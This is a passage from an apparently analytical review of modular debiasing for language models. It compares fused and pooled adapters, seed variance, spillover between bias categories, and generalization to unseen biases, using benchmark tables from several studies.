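A single adapter with its own fusion layer would be a fairer comparison. With only one adapter, its weight is always 1, so the query and key matrices have no effect. The value matrix would still add about 7.1 million trainable parameters. Longer training would also show whether the single adapters catch up. Without these tests, MAFIA gives no good estimate of how one adapter compares with two.

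### How much could be chance

Jain and colleagues report one score for each combination, with no margin of error. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights of new components and the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce different models.

Fairness can vary much more between runs than accuracy does. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) trained DeBERTa-Large to detect toxic comments with several seeds. Balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while a measure of unequal treatment between groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. MAFIA's fused sets on BERT similarly have nearly equal accuracy but gaps from 0.07 to 0.22. Noise could produce these differences, but the comparison doesn't prove that it did, because the two studies use different tasks and measures.

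*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, gives a rule for comparing two models that researchers have each trained once:

smallest meaningful difference = 1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.77σ

The standard deviation of the score between seeds, σ, was 0.108 on one measure of differences between ethnic groups, so two models would have to differ by 0.30 to be told apart. This estimate of σ is rough because it comes from only six runs.

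The rule also shows how stable MAFIA's scores would have to be for each comparison to mean something.

| Comparison | Difference in useful fairness | Largest σ at which it would be meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| BERT: all four, or gender and profession | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Multilingual BERT: gender and profession, or all four | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| BERT: race and profession, with or without religion | 0.09 | 0.032 |
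| Multilingual BERT: gender and profession, or race and religion | 0.23 | 0.083 |

The differences between the best sets are almost certainly too small to matter. The poor result for race and religion on multilingual BERT is more likely to be real, but it still requires caution because the rule applies to two models chosen in advance, and this comparison uses the best and worst of eleven fused sets. Some sets will score unusually well or badly by luck, so picking the extremes exaggerates the difference.

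Repeating the fusion training would not remove all the uncertainty, because each debiasing adapter also comes from one training run and each base model from one round of pretraining. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared versions of BERT that differed only in their pretraining seed, and measured gender bias in how they linked pronouns to occupations. The average score was 0.45, with a spread of 0.11 between versions, and most of that variation came from pretraining. The best set of adapters for one version of BERT might therefore not be the best for another.

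Testing every combination several times would take a lot of compute. Four adapters have 15 combinations, five have 31 and ten have 1,023. A smaller first step would be to repeat the tests for only the best pair, the worst pair and the full set. If the race and religion pair kept doing badly across ten or so runs, interference between the two adapters would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Spillover from single adapters

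If the uneven pattern isn't noise, it could come from spillover, where an adapter for one category changes the bias in another. The single-adapter results show spillover most directly. The table gives the gap for each category.

| Adapter | BERT: gender | BERT: race | BERT: religion | Multilingual BERT: gender | Multilingual BERT: race | Multilingual BERT: religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
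| None | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Gender | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Race | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Religion | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Profession | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The gender, race and religion adapters each reduce the gap in their own category on both models. This is better evidence than anything in the fused results that the adapters do what they were trained to do. But the improvement for religion on BERT is tiny, and the narrow range of ratings probably accounts for some of the other improvements.

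Of the twelve spillover effects that these three adapters have on each other's categories, six are harmful, five are helpful and one is zero. For example, the race adapter reduces BERT's gender gap as much as the gender adapter does, but it raises the religion gap from 0.07 to 0.19.

On multilingual BERT, the same kind of adapter has the opposite effects. It more than doubles the gender gap and reduces the religion gap by about a third. If race and religion were consistently linked in the training text, the spillover should be similar on both models. Because it isn't, no one could have predicted the results on one model from the results on the other.

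Spillover from single adapters also doesn't predict which pairs work. On multilingual BERT, the race and religion adapters each reduce both the race and religion gaps when used alone. When fused, they raise the race gap from 0.20 to 0.39 and the religion gap from 0.22 to 0.44. The problem, if real, therefore comes from combining the adapters or from training the fusion layer.

### Evidence from other debiasing methods

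Chand and colleagues carried out the largest study of spillover, though they did not test adapters. They applied four methods to ten models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, from families including LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one category of bias, either gender, race, religion or profession. They then tested every resulting model on all four categories.

Two of the methods remove a "bias direction" from a model's internal vectors. To find the gender direction, the researchers compare the vectors for phrases such as "He is" and "She is". They then compute

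new vector = old vector − the part of it that lies along the bias direction

Logit steering does this in the model's second-to-last layer, while activation patching does it in the last five. Prompt debiasing adds an instruction to avoid a particular stereotype, with examples. BiasEdit trains small networks to change some of the model's weights so that the model assigns equal probability to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

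The main measure is ICAT, StereoSet's combined score for language ability and lack of stereotyping. It improved significantly for the targeted category in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%). For the other categories, it worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 tests (31.5%).

These percentages alone don't show whether the harm exceeds the benefit, because one is the share of improvements in targeted categories and the other is the share of losses in untargeted ones. A full comparison would also need the losses in targeted categories and the improvements in untargeted ones.

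The average changes suggest that the methods often damage the model in general. ICAT for profession fell by an average of 3.20 points when the methods targeted race and 3.16 points when they targeted profession itself. If the methods had only shifted bias from one category to another, the targeted category should have improved. Both averages are statistically significant, but only narrowly, and about one of the sixteen pairs of target and test category would be significant by chance.

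Most of the methods also failed more than half the time to lower the stereotype score in the category they targeted. BiasEdit lowered it in 72.5% of its experiments, prompt debiasing in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. The side effects of methods that usually fail may be a poor guide to those of a method that works. Even BiasEdit's success is hard to interpret, since its networks also train on StereoSet examples.

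Religion showed the largest helpful and harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that religion is closely entangled with other biases inside the models, but also point out that the benchmark has few items on it. Their test has 78 items on religion, 242 on gender, 827 on profession and 976 on race. One religion item changes the score by 1.3 points, and for a stereotype score near 50 the margin of error is about ±11 points, compared with ±3 for race. Chance alone would tend to produce more extreme spillovers in categories with fewer items, and gender, which has the second-fewest items, also had the second-most extreme spillovers.

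Another limitation is that Chand and colleagues use StereoSet's two-sentence items, and Blodgett and colleagues found flaws in every one they sampled. A model can also be damaged even as its stereotype score falls. One of the three largest helpful spillovers, all from BiasEdit, came with a drop of more than 20% in language modeling ability.

Other studies find that spillover is often helpful. Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use separate small models for each category, which makes their method more like a set of adapters. For each bias, they train one small model on stereotyped sentences and another on anti-stereotyped ones. They then adjust the scores that the main model gives to possible next words:

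new scores = main model's scores + α × (anti-stereotyped model's scores − stereotyped model's scores)

Tong and colleagues trained these helpers for one category at a time and tested GPT-2 Small on gender, race and religion. In the great majority of cases, bias in the other categories did not get worse, and it usually fell, though gender was the exception. Like Chand and colleagues, they measured stereotyping with StereoSet, so the two studies' disagreement cannot be due to the benchmark alone. But Tong and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not test several helpers together.

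Lan and colleagues found that debiasing BERT for gender and race had mixed effects on other biases. They trained the whole model to make similar predictions for prompts that differ only in the group they mention. On CrowS-Pairs, five of the seven other categories moved closer to the ideal score of 50, including religion (from 71.4 to 43.8) and sexual orientation (from 67.9 to 45.2). Nationality got slightly worse, from 62.9 to 64.2, and age went from 55.2 to 63.2, though the change in age amounts to only about seven of its 87 sentence pairs.

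The kind of training may also affect spillover. Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) teach chat models a procedure for handling stereotypes in *Debias It Yourself*, with steps such as recognizing a stereotype, considering why it may be wrong and replacing it. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on gender examples alone also reduced bias in other categories, by up to 14.8 percentage points. A general procedure can apply to any group, whereas an adapter trained by swapping "he" and "she" is less likely to affect religious bias. Some versions of the method also tell the model to revise its answers, so training may not account for all of the improvement.

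### Interference that appears only in combinations

Most research on spillover covers debiasing one category at a time, but developers who combine adapters need to know what happens when they debias several at once. In *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*, Cheng, Ge and Liu (2022) tested debiasing for gender, race and religion separately, in pairs and all together. In one experiment, they trained models to detect toxic comments while limiting the differences in error rates between groups. The table shows those differences, so lower scores are better.

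| Category debiased | Gender | Race | Religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 | 117.50 |
| Gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 | 79.86 |
| Race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 | 82.31 |
| Religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 | 104.20 |

Debiasing for gender reduced religious bias almost as much as debiasing for religion did, but debiasing for religion made gender and racial bias slightly worse. If adapters behaved this way, a small set could work well, but only if it covered the right categories. A gender adapter would be more useful than a religion adapter, even to someone concerned about both biases.

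Cheng and colleagues used a different measure for models debiased in two or three categories, so those scores cannot be compared with the ones in the table. The total score was 37.40 for gender and race, 34.98 for gender and religion, 32.79 for race and religion, and 30.65 for all three. Adding gender to the best pair reduced the total by only about 7%. As in MAFIA's fused sets, targeting a category did not guarantee the best result for it. The model debiased for race and religion had the lowest gender bias of the four, 4.44 compared with 5.65 for the model debiased for all three.

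Another experiment debiased word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. It removed the directions associated with one bias, then those associated with another. The measure is the average distance between words for groups and words for stereotypes, so here higher scores are better.

Removing gender bias barely changed the race score, from 0.892 to 0.894, which counts as no spillover by the usual test. Removing racial bias from the original embeddings raised the race score to 0.925, but removing gender bias first cancelled that gain, leaving the score at 0.892.

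The same thing may not happen in MAFIA, because fused adapters work in parallel rather than one after another and BERT's vectors change with context. But the experiment shows that two interventions can interfere even when neither appears to affect the other's category.

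## One adapter for all biases, or one for each

A pooled adapter, trained on data from all bias categories together, needs no fusion layer and cannot interfere with other debiasing adapters. But one small module has to learn several corrections at once, and a developer cannot switch off just one of them.

Adapters specialized for each bias do better than one adapter trained for all of them when a large fusion layer combines the specialized adapters. When researchers add separately trained modules together instead, a single module trained for both biases usually does better.

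### MAFIA's pooled adapter

Jain and colleagues trained one adapter of their usual size on the augmented text for gender, race, religion and profession. They then trained a task adapter on top of it and tested the model on sentence similarity.

| Model | Correlation | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap | Useful fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no debiasing | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
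| Pooled adapter | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Four fused adapters | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

The pooled adapter scores below BERT without debiasing because its ratings agree less well with human ones. Its average gap between groups is almost the same as BERT's (0.107 compared with 0.113). It still does better than any of the four specialized adapters used alone, which score between 0.39 and 0.60. On this test, a developer who can use only one adapter and no fusion layer would do better to train it on the pooled data than on a single category.

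Jain and colleagues conclude that a single adapter struggles to debias a model in every category. But most of the pooled adapter's disadvantage comes from the similarity task. If it kept its gap but had the fused model's correlation, its useful fairness would be 0.84 × (1 − 0.107) ≈ 0.75, which would close about 0.12 of the 0.14 difference between the two models.

The fusion layer adds 21 million trainable parameters, which could easily explain the better correlation. Every fused set reaches at least 0.81, however large its gap, while no debiasing adapter without a fusion layer gets above 0.71.

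The pooled adapter is also small for the range of biases it has to cover. It has 0.9 million parameters, the same as each specialized adapter, so the four specialized adapters together have four times its capacity. Xie and Lukasiewicz used an adapter eight times as wide for religious bias alone.

The pooled adapter has a smaller gap than seven of the eleven fused sets, so specialization does not reliably make the model fairer. However, Jain and colleagues do not report how widely the pooled adapter's ratings vary, and a narrow range would make its gap look better than it is.

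A fairer test would fuse four adapters trained on the same pooled data, with only their random seeds differing. If that model also scored 0.77, giving each category its own adapter would have added nothing. The age-only adapter in Open-DeBias doesn't settle the question either, because it also lacked a fusion layer.

### Gender and age in one adapter

*Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* compares joint and separate training on PAN16, a dataset of about 200,000 tweets. The model predicts whether a tweet mentions another user. Each tweet is also labelled with its author's gender (male or female) and age (five groups), which the debiasing should hide.

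As in DAM's other tests, debiasing is measured by how well an attacker, also called a probe, can recover each attribute. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50% for gender and 20% for age, so scores close to those are best. The table shows percentages averaged over three runs on BERT-base.

| What the researchers trained | Attributes targeted | Task accuracy | Probe: gender | Probe: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
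| Task adapter only | None | 92.3 | 70.0 | 42.9 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | Gender | 93.3 | 54.2 | 29.7 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | Age | 88.9 | 54.5 | 22.0 |
| One adapter for task and debiasing | Both | 89.9 | 52.9 | 21.8 |
| DAM (separate adapters, then fusion) | Gender | 92.3 | 52.8 | 28.1 |
| DAM (separate adapters, then fusion) | Age | 92.1 | 59.2 | 21.2 |
| DAM (separate adapters, then fusion) | Both | 92.4 | 51.6 | 22.0 |
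| Whole model | Gender | 92.8 | 53.8 | 26.9 |
| Whole model | Age | 93.8 | 56.3 | 21.9 |
| Whole model | Both | 92.4 | 52.0 | 27.4 |

The DAM paper argues that separate adapters avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses one skill while learning another. If the same weights have to hide both gender and age, a change that helps with gender can undo some of the progress on age. Freezing each adapter after training protects what it has learned.

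Their evidence comes from retraining the whole model. When debiasing targets age alone, the probe recovers age with 21.9% accuracy, and when it targets both attributes, accuracy rises to 27.4%. The researchers describe the jointly trained model as unable to debias age, which is too strong, since the probe reaches 42.3% on a model retrained without debiasing. The 27.4% result also has a standard deviation of 5.4 points over the three runs, about as large as the 5.5-point rise they attribute to forgetting.

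The single adapter shows no forgetting on BERT-base. It hides each attribute slightly better when trained for both than when trained for that attribute alone, and it hides age as well as DAM does. However, its task accuracy is 2.5 points lower than DAM's. The adapter trained for age alone is even less accurate, so the loss does not seem to come from covering two attributes.

Forgetting is easier to see on BERT-Mini, a version about a tenth the size. When the researchers retrained the whole model for both attributes, the probe's accuracy was 59.1% on gender and 24.9% on age, compared with 54.6% and 22.3% when they targeted each attribute alone. These results varied little between runs. A single adapter for both attributes lost about two points on age and nothing on gender. DAM did better on both attributes, at 53.3% and 21.9%. Two debiasing objectives may interfere with each other more when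 a model has less capacity. If so, a larger single adapter might be enough to avoid the problem.

DAM only partly tests separate training, because its large fusion layer trains on both debiasing objectives together. The debiasing adapters' contribution is even less clear because the fusion layer gives them weights only slightly above 0, while the task adapter gets a weight close to 1. Adapters with small weights can still matter if their outputs are large, but the fusion layer may have learned much of the debiasing itself.

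The two attributes are also closely linked in this dataset. Targeting gender alone lowers DAM's score for age from 42.9% to 28.1%, and targeting age alone lowers its score for gender from 70.0% to 59.2%. This overlap makes PAN16 an easy case for pooling. Attributes with less in common could be harder to combine in one adapter.

### Adding modules that have never worked together

Sparse subnetworks store debiasing as changes to a small share of the model's weights. They provide a cleaner test because no fusion layer adjusts the modules to each other. In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) trained one subnetwork for gender and another for age, then added both to the model without further training. They compared the result with one subnetwork trained for both attributes.

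Each subnetwork's training loss has terms for the task, the debiasing and the number of weights the subnetwork changes. All the subnetworks use the same task classifier, which encourages them to produce compatible vectors. The researchers either trained the subnetworks after the model had learned the task, or alternated between training the model on the task and training the subnetworks. The table shows averages over five runs on PAN16 with BERT-base and adversarial debiasing.

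| When the subnetworks trained | Subnetworks used | Task accuracy | Probe: gender | Probe: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | None | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| After the task | Gender | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| After the task | Age | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
| After the task | Gender and age, added | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |
| After the task | One for both | 93.6 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Alongside the task | Gender | 93.5 | 53.0 | 32.2 |
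| Alongside the task | Age | 93.5 | 53.8 | 30.1 |
| Alongside the task | Gender and age, added | 93.5 | 52.8 | 30.2 |
| Alongside the task | One for both | 93.8 | 52.3 | 28.3 |

Adding the two subnetworks works fairly well, hiding each attribute about as well as its own subnetwork does alone. But the subnetwork trained for both attributes does better, especially when it is trained after task training. The probe then gets 52.6% on gender instead of 57.7%, a difference too large to be variation between runs, and task accuracy is 1.3 points higher.

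Interference is stronger on BERT-Mini. With subnetworks trained alongside the task, the probe scores 55.9% on gender when only the gender subnetwork is used. Adding the age subnetwork raises that to 60.7%, which nearly doubles the probe's margin over guessing. With one subnetwork for both attributes, the probe scores 55.5%.

With adversarial debiasing, joint training hid the attribute better in all eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two training schedules and two attributes. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tried an objective that brings the vectors of different groups closer together. That objective mostly hid the attributes less well than adversarial debiasing did, and neither approach was consistently better with it.

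Size does not explain the advantage of joint training here. The researchers limited every subnetwork on BERT-base to 1% of the model's weights. In the version trained alongside the task, the age subnetwork used the full 1%, while the gender subnetwork needed only 0.01%, or roughly 11,000 weights. The single subnetwork for both attributes was therefore no larger than the two separate ones combined.

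These results also cast doubt on the loss of accuracy that DAM reported for a single adapter. Hauzenberger and colleagues' adapter for both attributes had a task accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 86.9% for gender alone, 86.1% for age alone, and 87.3% for an adapter with no debiasing. Hiding two attributes should not make a model better at detecting mentions, so the training settings probably differed in some other way. Small differences in adapter accuracy on this dataset are therefore poor evidence for or against using a single adapter.

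*Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024) introduces ConGater, which also uses a separate gate for each attribute. It trains each gate at full strength on the task and the debiasing loss for that attribute. Developers can add the gates to a finished model or train them alongside the task, which also lets the task classifier adapt to the debiasing. No gate's loss covers another attribute, so training does not directly optimize the gates to work together, and they could interfere with each other as the subnetworks do.

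### Specialized adapters with 500 examples each

Removing adapters often removes training data too, as in Open-DeBias. Raj and colleagues avoid this by giving every adapter the same number of examples, though they divide the data by debiasing technique and type of text instead of by bias category.

Replacing stereotypes is one of their five techniques, which come from psychology. Another is imagining a person who contradicts the stereotype. The biased texts are opinions, discriminatory actions or events that lead someone to form a biased opinion. For each of three chat models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, the researchers trained nine adapters:

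- five for one technique each, using all three types of text
- three for one type of text each, using all five techniques
- one for every technique and type of text

These are LoRA adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to the model's weight matrices. Each adapter gets 500 debiasing examples and 100 ordinary instructions, with a fifth of them held out from training. The pooled adapter's debiasing examples are split across five techniques, so it gets only about 100 of each, a fifth as many as a specialized adapter. The five specialized adapters together use 2,500 debiasing examples.

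On the smallest model, the five techniques and a version that uses all of them reduce bias by similar amounts, though the combined version does slightly worse than the best single technique. Some versions of the method also use prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapters. In those versions, "all strategies" means the prompt lets the model choose a technique.

The pooled adapter has little effect by itself. Raj and colleagues measure how far each model's scores are from the ideal on five bias benchmarks. The averages of their published scores are below, where lower is better.

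| Model | No adapter | Pooled adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| Qwen, 27 billion parameters | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 10.3 | 10.9 |

Making the pooled adapter larger did not help on the smallest model, where the average was 14.4 with the smallest adapter tested and 15.0 with the largest. With so few examples, capacity probably does not limit the adapter's performance.

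The main results for training without prompts or revision are mostly inconclusive. Of 18 comparisons with the original models, two show a clear improvement and one shows a clear deterioration. If training barely changes a model's bias, choosing between specialized and pooled adapters cannot make much difference.

The five techniques are alternative ways to handle the same stereotype, so a model that has learned one may not need the others. A gender adapter and a religion adapter trained on swapped words address different stereotypes, so they cannot replace each other as easily. The similar results across techniques therefore do not show that a model can do without a separate adapter for each bias category.

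For studies of bias categories, the experiment's design is more useful than its results. A similar test could divide 2,500 questions among five specialized adapters and compare them with one pooled adapter trained on all 2,500. The nine adapters here cannot be used for that comparison because each already pools nine bias categories, including religion, age and disability.

### Debiasing without a list of categories

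A pooled adapter still covers only the categories in its training data. In *Unlabeled Debiasing in Downstream Tasks via Class-wise Low Variance Regularization*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2024) train an adapter using only the labels for the task, so it needs no list of categories and no labels for people's gender, race or age.

Suppose the task is to predict occupations from biographies. The method encourages the model to give all surgeons similar vectors, whatever their other characteristics. If a male and a female surgeon have the same vector, a probe cannot tell them apart. For each occupation, training keeps a running center:

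center = (1 − ω) × average vector in this batch + ω × previous center

It then minimizes

loss = task loss + λ × (total distance between vectors and their centers) + center loss

The center loss penalizes errors in classifying the centers, which keeps the occupations distinct. Masoudian and colleagues set ω to 0.3 and λ to 0.1. Without the running center and the center loss, accuracy on occupations falls from 84.0% to 80.2%.

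They compare the method with adapters trained adversarially to hide a labeled attribute. The table shows BERT-base results, with task accuracy followed by the probe's balanced accuracy.

| Task and hidden attribute | No debiasing | Adversarial, with attribute labels | Low variance, no attribute labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, gender | 84.3 / 67.0 | 84.2 / 61.9 | 84.0 / 59.2 |
| Hate speech, race | 80.0 / 93.3 | 79.8 / 75.6 | 81.7 / 66.7 |
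| Mentions (PAN16), gender | 92.4 / 70.7 | 92.2 / 54.2 | 91.3 / 54.4 |
| Mentions (PAN16), age | 92.4 / 42.4 | 92.1 / 21.7 | 91.3 / 21.9 |

On PAN16, low-variance training hides both attributes almost as well as adversarial training, but its task accuracy is a little under a point lower. On the other two tasks, it hides gender and race better. This is strong evidence that one module can cover several attributes. The comparison slightly favors the new method, though, because the researchers tuned ω but used a fixed debiasing strength for the adversarial adapters.

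The method reduces differences within a class but not between classes. If most nurses in a dataset are women, a probe can still predict that a vector near the center for nurses belongs to a woman. Like DAM, the method does nothing to balance the model's errors between groups. It also needs a task with distinct classes, so it would not work directly for rating sentence similarity.

Masoudian and colleagues argue that most other methods need separate labels and training for each attribute, so the work grows in proportion to the number of attributes. Going from two attributes to ten would require five times as many sets of labels and training runs, while their method would still need one run and no attribute labels.

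The argument is strongest for labels, which developers would have to collect again for each new task. It is weaker for training, since one adapter can learn to hide several labeled attributes in the same run. Adapters trained on swapped words need a word list for each category, but not labels for individual people.

### When to pool and when to separate

Pooling is better when a developer knows the bias categories in advance and always wants to reduce all of them. Joint training can balance the objectives, and the model runs faster without a fusion layer. The pooled module should be larger than an adapter for one category, especially if the categories have little in common.

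Separate modules are more useful when people need different kinds of debiasing at different times. An example from the DAM paper is a search engine that should ignore gender for "how to become CEO?" but may need it for "earliest pregnancy symptoms". A pooled adapter could only be turned on or off for all biases at once. To offer every combination of five categories, a developer would need 31 jointly trained modules, compared with five separate ones.

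Separate training also suits developers whose labels come from different datasets, such as one that records age and another that records religion. The adversarial experiments on PAN16 do not test this, because every tweet in that dataset has labels for both attributes studied.

A developer could also combine only the categories that overlap. MAFIA's gender and profession adapters cover nearly the same bias, so one adapter could probably replace both, while race and religion keep their own. Nobody has tested this on MAFIA, but it would reduce the number of adapters and still let the developer turn mitigation on or off separately for most biases.

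## Biases, languages and tasks outside the training data

A small set of debiasing adapters is most useful if it also works beyond its training data. Open-DeBias and MAFIA both report effects on unseen biases, other languages and other tasks. But most of their tests use the full set of adapters, five in Open-DeBias and four in MAFIA, so they rarely show whether a smaller set would generalize as well.

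For unseen biases, the clearest test of how the number of adapters matters is the reduction from five to three on BBQ. For other tasks, MAFIA tests fifteen combinations of adapters on sentence similarity and makes a smaller comparison on toxic comments. Neither study varies the number of adapters in a language other than English.

### Questions written from photo captions

Rani and colleagues built OpenBiasBench to test biases that BBQ leaves out. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 150,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption, the model listed possible biases, wrote a multiple-choice question about each one and marked whether the caption states the answer. If it does, the question counts as disambiguated; otherwise, the correct answer is "unknown". After the researchers removed outliers and merged overlapping groups, 473,602 questions remained in 31 categories,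 though the published results list 32.

One item pairs a caption about a woman under a pink umbrella in the city with a question about the weather, and the labeled answer is "unknown". A model that answers "rainy" is guessing, but it isn't stereotyping anyone. Bike type, cat breed and time of day are also categories. Much of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model makes unsupported guesses, a broader problem than social bias.

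To validate the questions, two annotators checked a random sample of 5,000. They judged five things, including whether the question suits the caption and whether the caption contains the answer. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but kappa does not measure how many questions met it, since two annotators who rejected the same half of the questions would agree perfectly. The paper does not report the share of questions they approved.

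Some of the labels are doubtful. One caption mentions a man holding a small baby, and his familial status is labeled "parent", although he could be an uncle or a babysitter. A model that answers "parent" is therefore scored as correct for making the kind of assumption the benchmark should detect. For a caption about a military cargo plane, "military aircraft" is labeled correct and "cargo plane" is labeled wrong.

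In the main experiment, the five adapters cover age, gender, geography, size and weather, with 300 training questions each. The table shows DeBERTa-V3-Large's accuracy on the eight unseen categories that the researchers highlight.

| Unseen category | RACE training only | Five adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Season | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Physical appearance | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Skill level | 0.64 | 0.94 |
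| Familial status | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Cleanliness | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Meal time | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Culture | 0.37 | 0.87 |

The average rises from 0.59 to 0.89, but the score of 0.92 on race is weak evidence of generalization. The model already scored 0.88 there after training on ordinary reading comprehension questions, so the adapters added little. The paper relies more on comparisons with the pretrained model, which scores only 0.12 on race. That model is a poor baseline because it was never trained to answer multiple-choice questions.

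Culture improves by 50 points, but its overall score hides a failure. In an appendix, the overall figure is 0.89, with 0.99 on ambiguous questions and 0.07 on disambiguated ones. (The 0.87 in the main text matches the appendix's result for adapters trained on BBQ, so it may come from the wrong experiment.) The overall score depends on how many questions of each kind a category has:

overall accuracy = share ambiguous × ambiguous accuracy + share disambiguated × disambiguated accuracy

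For culture, the three published accuracies imply that about 89% of the questions are ambiguous, since 0.89 × 0.99 + 0.11 × 0.07 ≈ 0.89. A model that always answered "unknown" would also score about 0.89. The adapters do no better, and they get almost every question wrong when the caption states someone's culture.

The result for race is more convincing. About 62% of the race questions are ambiguous, so always answering "unknown" would score 0.62. The model gets 0.99 on the ambiguous questions and 0.81 on the others.

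### Is it all one habit?

The adapters may succeed on unseen biases because they all learn to answer "unknown" when the evidence is missing. If so, accuracy on ambiguous questions should carry over to new categories better than accuracy on disambiguated ones, which require a different skill, finding the right answer in the text.

Rani and colleagues publish results for all 32 categories, so readers can check this. The next table averages those results for the adapters trained on OpenBiasBench, weighting each category equally.

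| Model | Trained categories: ambiguous | Trained: disambiguated | Unseen categories: ambiguous | Unseen: disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

Both models do about as well on unseen categories as on trained ones when the correct answer is "unknown", but much worse on unseen categories when it isn't. A shared habit would produce this pattern.

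However, the comparison is flawed because about half the questions in all five training categories are disambiguated, while very few are in most of the unseen ones. Those few may be unusual captions or labeling mistakes. Five unseen categories (race, season, time of day, activity level and transportation) have a more even mix. On these, DeBERTa averages 0.86 on disambiguated questions, almost the same as on its training categories, but only 0.67 on ambiguous ones. RoBERTa averages 0.60 on disambiguated questions and 0.81 on ambiguous ones. The habit therefore fits RoBERTa better than DeBERTa.

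The evidence on RoBERTa is much stronger for adapters trained on BBQ and tested on OpenBiasBench. The table shows six categories. The share of ambiguous questions is calculated from the three accuracies.

| Category | Share ambiguous | Ambiguous accuracy | Disambiguated accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 98% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Familial status | 92% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
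| Culture | 89% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Race | 62% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Age | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Gender | 50% | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

The model's overall score on socioeconomic status is nearly perfect, even though it gets essentially every answerable question wrong. Age and gender have an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, so the same behavior halves the score there. For example, the model fails to answer that a boy is young even when the caption says he is. Both categories also have their own BBQ adapter.

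Across all 32 categories, this model averages 0.93 on ambiguous questions and 0.13 on disambiguated ones. Pretrained RoBERTa, which had no training on questions, gets 0.18 on the disambiguated ones. The paper does not list the wrong answers, but since the model almost always answers "unknown" when that is correct, it probably also gives that answer to questions that the context resolves. The table's caption describes RoBERTa as doing notably well on disambiguated cases and less consistently on ambiguous ones, but the figures show the reverse.

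This is overuse of "unknown". A system that declines to say who caused an accident, even when the report names the driver, is useless for that question, though it may treat no group unfairly. A milder form of the same problem may explain RoBERTa's low scores on BBQ's disambiguated questions.

DeBERTa with BBQ-trained adapters does not fit the simple explanation. It averages 0.70 on ambiguous questions and 0.54 on disambiguated ones, far below the 0.98 it gets on both kinds in BBQ. It scores 0.05 on ambiguous questions about activity level and 0.40 on those about gender, even though it has an adapter for gender identity. If it had learned a general rule about missing evidence, it should have applied the rule here too, so it seems to have learned something closer to a rule for questions that look like BBQ's.

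Some of these errors come from poor labels. For example, the labeled answer to one activity question about a man cresting a wave on a lake is "unknown". A model that answers "high" is marked wrong, though that answer is hardly evidence of bias.

If adapters teach a shared habit that works across categories, ambiguous questions would not require an adapter for each category, and two or three categories might teach the habit as well as five. Disambiguated questions are less predictable, since a model may need varied examples to learn when *not* to say "unknown". Rani and colleagues did not test one or three adapters on OpenBiasBench, where scores have far more room to differ than on BBQ.

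### A group that no adapter covers

MAFIA's test of an unseen bias has no "unknown" option, so the same habit cannot explain its result. Jain and colleagues trained models to detect toxic comments, using data from Jigsaw, a public competition. The competition was about a common fault in such detectors, which may learn to flag harmless statements like "I am a gay man" because toxic comments often mention certain groups.

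The competition's measures use AUC, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Besides the AUC on all comments, there are three versions for each group:

- Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention the group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. It is low if the detector flags harmless mentions.
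- BNSP AUC compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It is low if the detector misses abuse of the group.

For each version, the competition combines the scores for N groups with a power mean:

combined score = [(score₁⁻⁵ + … + score_N⁻⁵) ÷ N]^(−1/5)

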